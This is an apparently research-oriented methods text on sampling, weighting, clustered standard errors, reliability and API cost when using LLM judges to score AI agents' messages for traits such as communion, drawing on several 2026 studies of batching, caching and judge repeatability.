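The example also assumes that every output received a number. If the judge can answer "not applicable", the researcher has to estimate the total score and the number of scorable outputs separately, weighting both, and then divide the total by the number. The usable sample also shrinks. If 80% of task messages give the agent no occasion to show closeness or care, the 56 in the sample yield about 11 scores.

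### Forgetting the weights

The plain average of the 120 scores is 2.06, which is off by 0.37 because chats make up a third of the sample but only a fifth of the log. That error is almost seven times the standard error, and a larger sample with the same split would still have it.

The Moltbook study shows how easily the choice of outputs can affect a published figure. Shekkizhar and Earle collected about 800,000 posts and 3.5 million comments from three weeks in early 2026. They measured how specific each comment was to its post as the overlap in content words minus the comment's average overlap with ten random posts. They then drew 2,000 post-comment pairs: 500 with high specificity, 1,000 with zero and 500 with negative. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each comment from 1 to 5 on how directly it responded to the post and on how much information it added, and also assigned it to one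 of six categories.

Stratifying by specificity suits a comparison of the strata, since a simple random sample might have had too few specific comments to compare reliably. Highly specific comments averaged 3.29 for responsiveness, and the judge classed 42.6% of them as substantive. Comments with zero specificity averaged 1.38, and 32.3% of them were spam.

But Shekkizhar and Earle also report figures for the whole sample, including a mean responsiveness of 1.85 and a spam rate of 28%, and they present the spam rate as a finding about Moltbook. They describe no weighting. If 1.85 is the plain average of the 2,000 ratings, then the 1,500 less specific comments averaged about 1.37. The average for the platform would be 1.56 if highly specific comments made up 10% of all comments, and 2.04 if they made up 35%. Their broad conclusion that most comments barely engage with the post holds across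 that range, but the 28% spam rate depends on the sample's 500/1,000/500 split.

An unweighted agreement figure is legitimate when it is presented as describing only the sample it came from. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports expert checks of a judge on a sample that deliberately covers both common and borderline scores. It presents the results as the judge's reliability on that sample and warns that they don't describe the judge's average agreement over the raw output.

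Weights also determine what a comparison between agents measures. Suppose a second agent has the same mean as the first for each kind of output, but wrote 1,000 task messages, 800 chats and 200 notes. Its weighted mean is 2.05 instead of 1.69, only because it chats more. This is a real difference in how much communion appears in the agents' writing. But a comparison of how warmly they write in a given situation should use the same weights for both, which removes the difference. Both averages are worth reporting, since an agent may chat more because of its disposition or because someone assigned it to answer messages.

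A similar choice arises when agents differ in how much they write. Moltbook's 22,651 commenting agents wrote about 156 comments each on average, but the median agent had commented on only four posts. A random sample of comments would therefore come mostly from the prolific agents. To describe the typical agent, a researcher has to sample agents first and then comments from each.

### Messages from the same thread

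An agent that has just apologised to a colleague will probably be gentle in its next message too, and a hostile partner can set the tone for an entire thread. Five messages from one thread therefore reveal less about the agent than five messages from separate threads. With *m* messages from each thread and a correlation ρ between scores in the same thread, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

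1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Suppose the 40 chats in the sample come from eight threads, five from each, and ρ is 0.4. The factor is 2.6, so the 40 chats give about as much information as 15 independent ones. The standard error for the agent rises from 0.055 to 0.068, even if the task messages and notes are independent.

If the researcher draws messages one at a time from the whole log, the ordinary formula still holds for the average of those 2,000 outputs. But researchers usually want to describe how the agent behaves in general, including in future threads. If an agent wrote all 400 of its chat messages in five long threads, then for that purpose the researcher has observed it on only five occasions, however many messages the judge reads.

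It is better to sample threads first and then take one or two messages from each. But if every thread is equally likely to be chosen, a message in a thread of three is more likely to be sampled than a message in a thread of sixty. Choosing threads with probability proportional to their length, and taking the same number of messages from each, corrects for this.

The standard error then has to reflect the threads. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for exam questions that come in groups, and it also works for messages in threads:

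clustered standard error = √(SE² + *S* ÷ *n*²)

SE is the ordinary standard error and *n* is the number of scores. *S* is the sum of the products from multiplying each score's deviation from the overall average by the deviation of every other score in the same thread. When scores in a thread tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows; when the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. In a stratified sample, *S* is calculated within each stratum, but a thread that runs across several strata is treated as a whole.

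The correction can be large. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

Researchers often overlook the dependence between turns in a conversation. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, analysed 202 conversations between people and chatbots (11,639 pairs of turns) to test whether various measures of the text were related to labels for manipulation. Of the 81 associations that looked significant when he treated turns as independent, 34 (42%) were no longer significant after he corrected for dependence. He also surveyed about 30 papers that used statistics on individual turns, and 26 made no correction.

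Schessl's effective sample size is

effective *n* = *n* × (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

where ρ is now the correlation between one turn and the next. It ranged from 435 to 10,394, depending on the measure. The lowest figure belongs to running totals, which carry earlier turns forward by construction. Measures of vocabulary and sentence structure had a correlation of about 0.5, which leaves a third of the nominal sample. Judge scores may be closer to these, though the correlation could be higher if the judge reads the preceding messages as context, because neighbouring scores then rest partly on the same text. The conversations came from only five German-speaking users, so the 42% may not apply elsewhere.

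Schessl also resampled whole conversations to avoid assuming a particular pattern of dependence. For an agent's log, this means randomly drawing as many threads as the original sample has, with replacement, recalculating the average, and repeating this about 2,000 times. The spread of those averages estimates the standard error.

Outputs from different threads can also be dependent. *RAW* (2026), which studies refusals in logged chatbot conversations, reports that in its largest group 92.9% of 36,410 conversations came from an IP address that appeared more than once. Treating these conversations as independent would leave the estimates unchanged but make them look too precise. An agent that talks to the same three colleagues all month presents a similar problem, and no statistical correction can make those three a broad sample of partners. Even short conversations need some correction. *Auditing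 Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used three answers per conversation, and most of its estimates of how far assistants mirror a user's politics had larger standard errors once it grouped the answers by conversation.

### How many outputs a trait score needs

The standard error describes the precision of one agent's average. How well the averages distinguish agents also depends on how much the agents differ. Suppose the true averages of the 12 agents have a standard deviation of 0.2, or a variance of 0.04. The stratified sample has an error variance of 0.003, so the reliability of the agent-level scores is 0.04 ÷ 0.043, or 0.93. If the standard deviation were only 0.05, the same error variance would give a reliability of 0.45.

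The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts how reliability grows with the number of outputs. If *r* is the reliability of one output and *k* is the number of outputs in the average,

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If a single output has a reliability of 0.20, an average over 20 outputs has a reliability of 20 × 0.20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.20), or 0.83. Reaching 0.90 takes 36 outputs, and reaching 0.95 takes 76. The formula assumes that the outputs are independent, so an average over 20 messages from only two threads has a reliability well below 0.83.

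In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, Jung and Na (2026) had 32 judge agents, each with its own persona, hold conversations with a chatbot on 15 tasks and rate its answers. A single judge's ratings had a reliability of 0.29 for distinguishing the tasks on which the chatbot did well from the others. Averaging the ratings raised this to 0.62 with four judges, 0.77 with eight and 0.93 with all 32. These values match the Spearman–Brown formula's predictions from 0.29, but the match doesn't test the formula because it is built into the statistic that Jung and Na used. A repeat of one task gives better evidence that averaging makes scores more stable. The individual judges' scores in the two runs were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.003), yet the average of all 32 changed by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

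With a fixed number of judge calls, scoring new outputs usually gives a more precise average than rescoring the same ones. The variance of a single score comes partly from differences between outputs and partly from the judge's inconsistency, and rescoring reduces only the second part. Suppose the two parts are 0.8 and 0.2, and there are 120 calls. If 120 outputs are scored once each, the error variance of the average is (0.8 + 0.2) ÷ 120, or about 0.008. If 40 outputs are scored three times each, it is (0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 3) ÷ 40, or about 0.022.

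Averaging works because random errors fall in both directions and cancel out. If a judge consistently scores messages 0.2 too high when they contain a teammate's name, that error doesn't cancel. If it raises an agent's average by 0.1, the average is still 0.1 too high after 2,000 outputs, but the standard error is so small that the wrong figure looks precise. Jung and Na acknowledge that their judges, which ran on one underlying model, may share biases of this kind.

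### Sampling to compare models

Models often do different work in different software, so a large number of outputs is not enough to attribute a trait to the underlying model. Zhao and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to deal with this problem in their study of 345,667 agent trajectories, which they call A-B-D (for agent behavioral data). The trajectories came from 21 benchmarks that publish their runs. Each trajectory had a model, a task, and a harness, which is the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it running.

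Zhao and colleagues first removed records they couldn't use, such as runs by models outside their target list and runs with fewer than five steps, which left 213,796 trajectories. They then dropped combinations of model, task and harness with fewer than 10 trajectories, and models that had done only one type of task. From the remaining 179,747, they took at most 30 per combination, for a final sample of 27,803 trajectories from 80 models.

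The cap limits how much any one combination can contribute. GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, supplied 65,915 of the original trajectories and only 90 of the final ones. But a benchmark can still contribute many trajectories if many models have run it in many harnesses, and two collections of runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, make up just over half the final sample. Where possible, Zhao and colleagues also balanced successful and failed runs, which overrepresents failures for a model that usually succeeds. They left out runs with several agents, so the sample provides little evidence about how agents treat one another.

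One study estimated the effect of each task and harness on each feature and subtracted it, instead of weighting the sample back to the original collection. This serves the same purpose as using common weights to compare two agents that chat different amounts. The adjusted figures estimate how models differ in comparable circumstances, and don't describe the average trajectory in the collection.

A feature then had to pass three tests to count as a trait. To test stability, Zhao and colleagues randomly split each model's trajectories on a task into halves and correlated the averages of the two halves. Because each average used only half the data, they applied the Spearman–Brown formula with *k* = 2 to estimate the reliability of the full set, and required at least 0.7. This excludes features that depend on a few unusual runs. Of 318 features, 179 passed.

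The second test was whether models ranked similarly on a feature across tasks. For example, the models that use the most affiliation words (such as *we*) in software engineering should also use the most in customer service. Zhao and colleagues required an average correlation of at least 0.3 between tasks, because correlations in research on human personality rarely exceed that, and 118 features remained. The last test was whether the models differed enough from each other, using the minimum ICC of 0.10 mentioned earlier. 79 features passed all three tests.

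Affiliation words had a stability of 0.98, a consistency of 0.73 and a single-trajectory reliability of 0.45. By the Spearman–Brown formula, 11 trajectories per model are enough to raise that reliability to 0.90. Insight words, which are at least related to meaning-making, had a single-trajectory reliability of 0.20 and would need 36 trajectories. Words about power were as stable as affiliation words but had a consistency of only 0.33. A ranking of models on power words could therefore be very repeatable on one task but hardly hold on the next. These figures are for word counts over whole trajectories, so judge scores of single messages will probably need larger samples.

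The same three tests would be useful for judge scores, but a biased judge's scores can pass them. Zhao and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120B's labels for the agents' actions with a person's on 56 steps. The judge marked planning in 22 steps and the person in 11, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.22. The share of planning in a tested model's behaviour still had a stability of 0.96.

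## What a judging run costs, and what batching does to the scores

Scoring 120 messages from each of 12 agents gives the judge 1,440 messages to read, and the bill depends on how the researcher packs them into prompts. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They charge one price for the text that goes into a model and a higher price, usually four to eight times as much, for the text that comes out. With tokens counted per call, the cost of a run is

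cost = calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × repeats × judges

Suppose the researcher wants scores for six qualities, including communion and meaning-making. Each rubric takes 500 tokens and each message takes 300. The judge replies with a score and a sentence or two of explanation, which takes 100 tokens per quality. At an illustrative $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a call that scores one message for one quality costs $0.0016 for the input and $0.0010 for the reply.

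| Plan | Calls | Input tokens per call | Output tokens per call | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24,000 messages, one quality per call | 144,000 | 800 | 100 | $374 |
| The 1,440 sampled messages, one quality per call | 8,640 | 800 | 100 | $22 |
| The same sample, six qualities per call | 1,440 | 3,300 | 600 | $18 |
| The same sample, six qualities and ten messages per call | 144 | 6,000 | 6,000 | $10 |

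Sampling saves by far the most. Of the remaining $22, $8.64 goes to rubrics, $5.18 to messages and $8.64 to replies. Criterion batching, which asks for several qualities in one prompt, saves $4.32 because the judge reads each message once instead of six times. Item batching, which puts several messages in one prompt, saves another $7.78 because ten messages share one copy of the rubrics. Neither reduces the cost of replies, since the judge still writes 100 tokens for every score. Even a single prompt with all 1,440 messages would cost about $9.50.

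Repeats and extra judges multiply the cost. At these prices, having two judges each score the sample three times, one quality per call, would cost $135. Whether the repeats are worth paying for depends on how consistent the judge is.

### Prices and hidden reasoning

The example uses round numbers for prices, but real prices vary widely. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at $0.10 and $0.40. At those prices, the 8,640 calls would cost $11 with Haiku and $1 with Flash-Lite.

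The cost of using a reasoning model is harder to predict because the model writes out intermediate working before it replies. The user may never see this text but pays for it at the output price. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three recent judges in September 2026 on 5,003 pairs, each made up of one criterion and a text such as an essay, a chatbot reply or a dialogue. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote about 100 hidden tokens per pair, Gemini 3.8 Flash about 600 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 790. The visible replies took only 60 to 75 tokens, so the example's allowance of 100 is realistic for the visible reply but far too low for the total output of some judges.

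With 600 hidden tokens per score, the example's cost rises from $22 to $74. Hidden tokens can also make a model with lower token prices more expensive to run. The totals that Rao and Callison-Burch report for Gemini 3.8 Flash work out at $0.75 and $3.75 per million tokens, which is cheaper than Claude Haiku 4.5. But the 8,640 calls would cost about $28 on Gemini 3.8 Flash with its usual reasoning, compared with $11 on Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning turned off. Setting the reasoning effort to high roughly doubled Gemini's bill in the study.

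A researcher should therefore estimate the cost by running a few dozen messages first and scaling up the actual bill. Counting the words in the visible replies would miss most of the cost for two of those three judges.

### Caching and delayed processing

Prompt caching is one of two ways to save money without changing anything the judge reads. The provider stores its processing of a prompt's opening and charges less when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic charges at most a tenth of the input price for text read from the cache, as does OpenAI for models from GPT-5.6 on. The shared opening must be at least 512 to 4,096 tokens long, depending on the model.

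In the example, a single 500-token rubric is below the minimum length for caching, but all six rubrics together come to 3,000 tokens, which is enough for some models. The rubrics and instructions have to come before the message because the cache only covers text before the first word that differs between prompts.

Xie and Alanwar give a simple way to compare caching with item batching. Let *S* be the number of shared tokens, *L* the length of one message, *k* the number of messages in a batch and *c* the cached price as a fraction of the full one. The input charged per message, in full-price tokens, is

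one message per call, cached: *c* × *S* + *L*

*k* messages per call, uncached: *S* ÷ *k* + *L*

Caching the rubrics and batching the messages cost the same when *c* is 1 ÷ *k*. With *c* at 0.1 and ten messages per batch, each method is billed for the equivalent of 0.1 × 3,000 + 300, or 600, full-price input tokens per message. Scoring one message per call with cached rubrics would therefore cost $10.37, the same as batches of ten without caching. Using both methods would lower the cost by another 78 cents, to $9.59.

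These sums leave out the charge for storing text in the cache. In Luna's runs, OpenAI charged $0.25 per million tokens, instead of the ordinary $0.20, for nearly all the input not read from the cache. A similar surcharge on the example's messages would add about 22 cents.

Caching also doesn't always save money. In the runs by Rao and Callison-Burch, about 80% of Luna's input came from the cache when it judged one criterion at a time, which cut the cost of that run from $3.45 to $1.84. Gemini's reported usage included no cached tokens. The prompts also put the criterion before the text, so each new criterion meant paying full price for Luna to read the same text again.

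The other method is delayed processing. Providers often call this batch processing, but each prompt stays separate and the judge receives the same input as it would otherwise. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced it in 2024 at half the normal price, with results due within 24 hours. The $22 run would then cost $11. Researchers studying last month's messages can nearly always wait a day. The terms can change, so researchers should check them before budgeting.

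### Several messages in one prompt

Item batching changes what the judge reads, and two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether that is safe.

Pipal and colleagues used 3,962 tweets about content moderation that trained research assistants had already labelled. Eight models labelled them again, with 1 to 1,000 tweets per prompt, for relevance, topic, stance and whether they described moderation as a problem or a solution. With 100 tweets per prompt, six of the eight models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the researchers saved over 80% of the token cost. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 1.1 points at any batch size. The other two models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, are small reasoning models. They lost 27 to 36 points with 250 or more tweets per prompt and often returned lists that the researchers' program couldn't read.

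The study's saving is larger than the example's because its models returned only labels. Batching ten messages cuts the example's cost by 43%, from $18 to $10. If the judge returned only a score, at perhaps five tokens per quality, the same batching would cut the cost by 78%, from $9.94 to $2.16. A researcher who wants an explanation with every score should expect a much smaller discount than the study's title suggests.

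Xie and Alanwar tested whether models give an item the same answer when the rest of the prompt changes. Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded 2,000 social-media comments for harm and 2,000 short answers from science students, first one at a time and then in random batches of 25. The researchers then reshuffled the items into new batches and compared the decisions, such as whether a comment was an insult or an answer was correct.

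Putting items in a new random batch changed 11–22% of the decisions. Trivial edits, such as rewording the instruction or renaming the items' labels, changed 4–8%. In one case, a student had correctly written that an organism's optimum condition lies within its range of tolerance. Qwen3-4B marked this answer correct when grading it alone. In three batches, it marked the answer partly correct twice and correct once, with high confidence each time. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6–15% of their decisions.

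Batching hardly changed the overall quality of the grading. Xie and Alanwar measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to an item people labelled positive than to one they labelled negative (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For the five smaller models, batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010.

Both results can hold because accuracy counts errors without recording which items they fall on. Suppose a judge makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions in one set of batches and gets 200 wrong. In a second set of batches it again gets 200 wrong, but only 130 are the same messages. It has changed its decision on 70 messages that it previously got right and 70 that it previously got wrong, or 14% of the total, yet its accuracy is 80% both times. In general, if *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates and *e*₁₂ is the share of items that are wrong both times,

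share of decisions that change = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2 × *e*₁₂

Pipal and colleagues shuffled their tweets once and kept that order, so each tweet had only one set of neighbours at each batch size. The study therefore couldn't test whether different neighbours would have changed a tweet's label. They also used commercial models, while the open-weight models in the other study were mostly small. Commercial models' labels may change less when a tweet's neighbours change, but the accuracy figures don't measure this.

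The instability arises because a language model scoring the twelfth message in a batch has already read all the others and written eleven scores. Xie and Alanwar tested both influences by stopping a model just before it wrote a decision and editing what came earlier. Replacing the earlier scores with those from a different batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9–26%. The first item, which has no scores before it, was the most stable when the researchers reordered its neighbours.

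How often a new batch changes a decision also depends heavily on how hard the judgement is. When the same models rated Yelp reviews, a new batch changed only 3–4% of the decisions about whether a review was positive. Most reviews are obviously positive or negative. Communion scores probably change more often, as the harm grades did, because many messages are as open to dispute as the ENFJ remark.

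Smaller batches only partly solve the problem. With five items per prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from those the model made on single items, compared with 12–23% for fifty. The researchers also had the models grade every batch in nine orders and took the majority vote. This multiplied the cost by nine, and more than half of the changes between batches remained.

### Ranking agents from batched scores

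A small effect on scores can change many decisions because some messages always lie close to the cutoff. Xie and Alanwar model each decision as whether an underlying score passes a cutoff. With the cutoff at the median, 4.5% of decisions change if the batch contributes 1% of the variance in the underlying scores, and 14.4% change if it contributes 10%. The number of changes grows with the square root of the batch's share of the variance, so it looks alarming even when the scores have moved little.

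Random, independent shifts from batching add little error to the average scores a researcher would use to rank agents. Suppose the other messages in a batch shift each communion score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the shifts are independent, the standard error of an agent's average over the stratified sample of 120 rises only from 0.055 to about 0.06.

The calculation is less favourable if the researcher fills each prompt with ten messages from one agent, which is the easiest way to arrange the files. If all ten scores in a prompt move together, the 12 prompts behave like 12 observations, and the standard error rises to about 0.10. Two agents would then have to differ by about 0.28 points to be distinguishable from noise, compared with 0.15 without batching. Neither study tested batches from a single author, so the size of any shared movement is unknown.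 Such movement would also be hard to detect, because the judge might score each message relative to the agent's usual warmth, which would shrink the differences between agents.

Mixing agents within each prompt is safer. In the example, each of the 120 prompts could contain one message from each of the 12 agents, with the order rotated so that every agent appears in each position ten times. Anything that raises or lowers every score in a prompt then affects all the agents equally, so it doesn't change how they compare.

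Mixing doesn't remove every problem, because batching can shift scores in one direction as well as scatter them. Gemma-4, one of the smaller models, flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it graded them one at a time and 31% when it graded them in batches. The researcher therefore has to score all the agents the same way and shouldn't compare a batched average with one from single-message calls.

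Even then, batching may shift the scores of some kinds of message more than others. In an earlier sample, Gemma-4 flagged 58% of the comments that targeted a race when it graded them one at a time and 35% when it graded them in batches, while GLM-4 flagged more of them in batches. If batching lowers the scores of brief practical messages more than those of effusive ones, an agent that mostly writes brief practical messages will rank lower, and averaging over more messages won't correct that.

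Single-message scores aren't necessarily the right ones, though. Xie and Alanwar compared decisions on items judged alone with the majority decision from fifteen random batches. The two differed on 8–18% of items. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the batch majority matched the human label in most of these disagreements. On the harm task, the four larger models separated harmful from harmless comments slightly better in batches. When they scored comments one at a time, they gave many the same score, which made those comments impossible to rank.

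Scoring each message in its own call keeps other messages from affecting its score. This matters most when someone will act on a single score, for example by picking out an agent's coldest reply for review or quoting a message as a typical 4. In the example, with cached rubrics, single-message calls cost about the same as batches of ten, so there is little reason to batch.

If there is no usable cache, a researcher can test whether batching is acceptable by scoring each of a few hundred messages alone and then in two different random batches. The test needs no human labels. If the agents' average scores barely change, batching is good enough for ranking the agents, even if a tenth of the individual scores change.

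### Several qualities in one prompt

Asking about each criterion separately raises the cost by less than it raises the number of calls. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their three judges once with a separate call for each criterion and once with all of a text's criteria in a single call. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but, as billed, cost 1.82 times as much for Luna, 1.79 for Gemini and 1.23 for DeepSeek. Caching and the routing of DeepSeek's requests affected these ratios. Luna's would have been 2.36 without caching, and DeepSeek's would have been 1.56 at its own list prices.

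Batching reduces cost by less than it reduces the number of requests, mostly because the judge still has to write a verdict for every criterion. Using a single call did reduce hidden reasoning, by about half for Luna and a third for the others. The judges may have repeated themselves less or thought less about each criterion, and we can't tell which from the cost alone.

In the example, separate calls cost only 1.24 times as much as combined ones ($22 compared with $18). Each quality has its own rubric, so separate calls repeat only the message. Rao and Callison-Burch also sent about 1,600 tokens of general instructions with every separate request. Adding instructions of that length to the example would bring the cost to $50 for separate calls and $23 for combined calls, a ratio of 2.2. If the instructions were cached at a tenth of the normal price, the ratio would fall to about 1.4.

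The evidence on how batching affects score quality differs between judges. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two models decide whether answers to medical and scientific questions met each item of a rubric. Putting all the items in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, and in seven of eight it also made the judges less likely to give the same answer when asked again.

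Combined calls mainly hurt the small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (3 billion parameters). It became more likely to mark a criterion as met, especially in the early and middle parts of the rubric. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. The researchers measured accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models, so the results show only indirectly how far each judge moved from human judgments.

Pipal and colleagues measured their models' accuracy against human labels. They fixed the batch size at 25 tweets and increased the number of labels each model had to give per tweet. With ten labels, every model except GPT-5-nano stayed within 2.2 percentage points of its accuracy with one label. With 25 labels, seven models lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points, and GPT-5-nano lost 15.5.

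They also tested whether the longer prompt caused the drop in performance. One prompt asked for only four labels but was padded with background text to match the length of the 25-label prompt. The models performed as well on it as on the short four-label prompt, so the extra tasks caused the drop. A long rubric for one quality may therefore reduce performance less than short rubrics for many qualities in the same prompt.

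These results suggest that scoring six qualities per call is reasonable with a capable judge and risky with a very small one. However, both studies used labels with fairly definite answers. Communion and meaning-making are less clear-cut, so one score could more easily influence another. A judge that finds a message generally admirable might score it high on both, and this halo effect would make the two qualities look more closely related than they are. Avoiding the risk costs about $4 in the example, and a researcher who plans to report correlations between qualities should pay it.

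If the researcher combines the qualities in one prompt, their order should be the same for every agent or random for every message. With a fixed order, the researcher can still compare agents fairly on one quality, but can't conclude that agents show more communion than meaning-making, because the qualities' positions in the prompt may have contributed to the difference.

Splitting one quality into smaller parts can cost more without improving the scores. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, compared several ways to have models grade essays, biology answers, an agent's DNA-ordering runs and responses to harmful requests. A method that broke the scoring scale into weighted subcriteria did consistently worse than simpler approaches, including the simplest, which put the whole scale in one prompt and asked for one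 score.

Calling the judge separately for each item on a list had no consistent advantage either, though it may help small models or rubrics with many definite items. The judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, their mini versions and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are all old now. Still, someone who wants to turn the communion scale into twenty yes-or-no questions, each with its own call, should first check on a small human-labelled sample whether the extra calls help.

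### Scoring before explaining

Many rubrics ask the judge to explain its score before giving it, in the hope that it will think more carefully. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared this order with giving the verdict first and explaining it afterwards, and with giving the verdict alone. Explaining afterwards produced the best balance overall. It had the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, and the explanations were more likely to support the verdict than those written first. Giving the verdict alone produced the most repeatable results.

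They suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken explanation and then follow it. But verdict-first judges, though better at recognising criteria that an answer met, were worse at recognising those it missed. On a communion scale, the corresponding error would be scoring marginal messages too high.

Putting the score first also allows a cheaper procedure. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the score can't influence it. The researcher can keep the same prompt and set a limit that stops the reply once the scores are complete. If one call scores six qualities, all six scores have to come before any explanation. If the scores take 30 tokens in total, the 1,440 calls cost $9.94 instead of $18, or $2.16 if the rubrics are also cached. Generating the full explanations for one message in ten would add less than a dollar, and researchers probably won't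 read more than that.

The shortcut saves money mainly with judges that don't reason before they reply. A reasoning judge works through its answer before it gives the first visible score, and the researcher pays for that reasoning even if the reply is short. The shorter reply also leaves out the quotations that the communion rubric asks for. If the judge has to find its evidence before choosing a score, it has to write the quotations first, and the researcher has to pay for them.

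Rao and Callison-Burch tested two decision models, newer systems that return only a probability for each permitted answer, with no written explanation. One of them, Jev, costs $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. At that price, scoring all 24,000 messages for all six qualities would cost about $3.33, less than an ordinary judge would cost for the sample. The researcher would no longer need to sample to save money on judging, although sampling would still matter for human labels.

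In 27 comparisons with three language-model judges, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. The four in which it was less accurate all used graded scales, as a communion rubric does. None of the tests concerned an agent's personality, and Jev gives no quotations that a researcher could check. It might work best as a filter that scores the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a more expensive judge. In simulations, this arrangement matched the accuracy of the best language-model judge for less than half its cost on seven of nine sets of texts. It was rarely much more accurate than the best single judge, because the other judges tended to make the same mistakes that Jev made most confidently.

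### What people cost

Human grading is far more expensive. Dev and colleagues asked three administrative assistants to grade 47 essays, which took about five hours, or roughly six minutes per essay. Three research assistants with little training in biology graded 48 biology answers in about four hours, or roughly five minutes per answer. The best automatic grader was as accurate as these people, and in some cases more so, and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. This was a pilot with only three non-experts per task, so it doesn't show that a model can replace trained coders.

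If a person needs one minute for each score, the example's 8,640 scores take 144 hours. At an illustrative $20 an hour, that is $2,880, about 130 times the $22 for the LLM judge. The ratio would be smaller for short messages, which take less time to read. Having two people score everything, so that the researcher can measure their agreement, would double the human cost.

A researcher who uses a judge still needs some human scores to check whether the judge is any good. If one person scores 200 messages for all six qualities at the same pace, the work takes 20 hours and costs $400. Moving from single calls to batches of ten saves only $12, which would pay for about 36 minutes of that person's time.

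## Whether judges agree with themselves and with one another

An agent's average communion score might rise from 2.1 in March to 2.5 in April because the agent became warmer. Scores can also change while the agent stays the same, if evaluators rerun the same judge, reword the rubric, switch to a newer judge model or change the other messages in a batch. Researchers have measured these effects separately, and replacing the judge usually changes scores much more than rerunning it.

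### Asking the same judge twice

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At zero, the model should always take the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same score.

A judge can give different verdicts on the same answers even at temperature zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at that setting, without changing the model version. The judges compared answers from ten chatbots with a reference answer to each of 500 questions from Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from real users' prompts. The flip rate, which is the share of pairs of runs in which a judge gave different verdicts, was 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

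Most of Gemini's verdicts never changed. On about seven comparisons in eight, it gave the same verdict in all ten runs. On the rest, its flip rate was about 40%. (A judge that picks one answer eight times and the other twice disagrees with itself in 16 of the 45 pairs of runs, or 36%.)

The likely cause is how providers run their models. They process many customers' requests together, and how they group the calculations affects rounding. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ. Ayyagari treats this as a hypothesis and didn't test it. All four judges ran on Google's cloud platform, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

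Temperature zero can also hide uncertainty. If a judge puts a probability of 55% on a 3 and 45% on a 4, it will return a 3 nearly every time at temperature zero. With the model's ordinary randomness, the average of many repeats would approach 3.45, which better summarizes the judge's probabilities. Averaging *n* independent repeats divides the random error by √*n*. If repeated scores of one message have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of three has a standard error of 0.29, and the average of five has a standard error of 0.22.

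Judges can repeat graded scores fairly well even with some randomness in sampling. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had open-weight models score machine-learning research proposals repeatedly at a temperature of 0.6, and the weighted kappa between repeats was 0.86 to 0.93. The figure may differ for communion, but a researcher can measure it by having the judge score a few hundred messages twice.

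Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for anyone who publishes a ranking. With Gemini as the judge, the top three and top five chatbots were the same in every run. With the two Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of the pairs of runs. Most of the doubt about which of two neighbouring chatbots was better came from the limited number of questions, which repeat runs can't fix. This supports the earlier advice to use extra calls on new messages when the aim is to measure an agent's average.

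### Giving more repeats to uncertain messages

Repeated scoring is more useful when individual scores matter, for example when a researcher wants to pick out an agent's coldest replies. The number of repeats can vary by reply. A file listing will probably get the same score every time, while the ENFJ remark might get a 2, a 3 or a 4.

Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, try to make the largest error in any message's average score as small as possible. If σ² is the variance of the judge's repeated scores for a message and *n* is the number of scores so far, their rule sends the next call to the message with the largest σ² ÷ *n*. The calls end up in proportion to the variances:

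calls for one message = total calls × σ² ÷ (sum of σ² over all messages)

Suppose three messages have variances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and there are 30 calls to divide among them. The rule gives them 3, 9 and 18 calls, so each average has a standard error of 0.18. With ten calls each, the standard error for the message with the highest variance would be 0.24.

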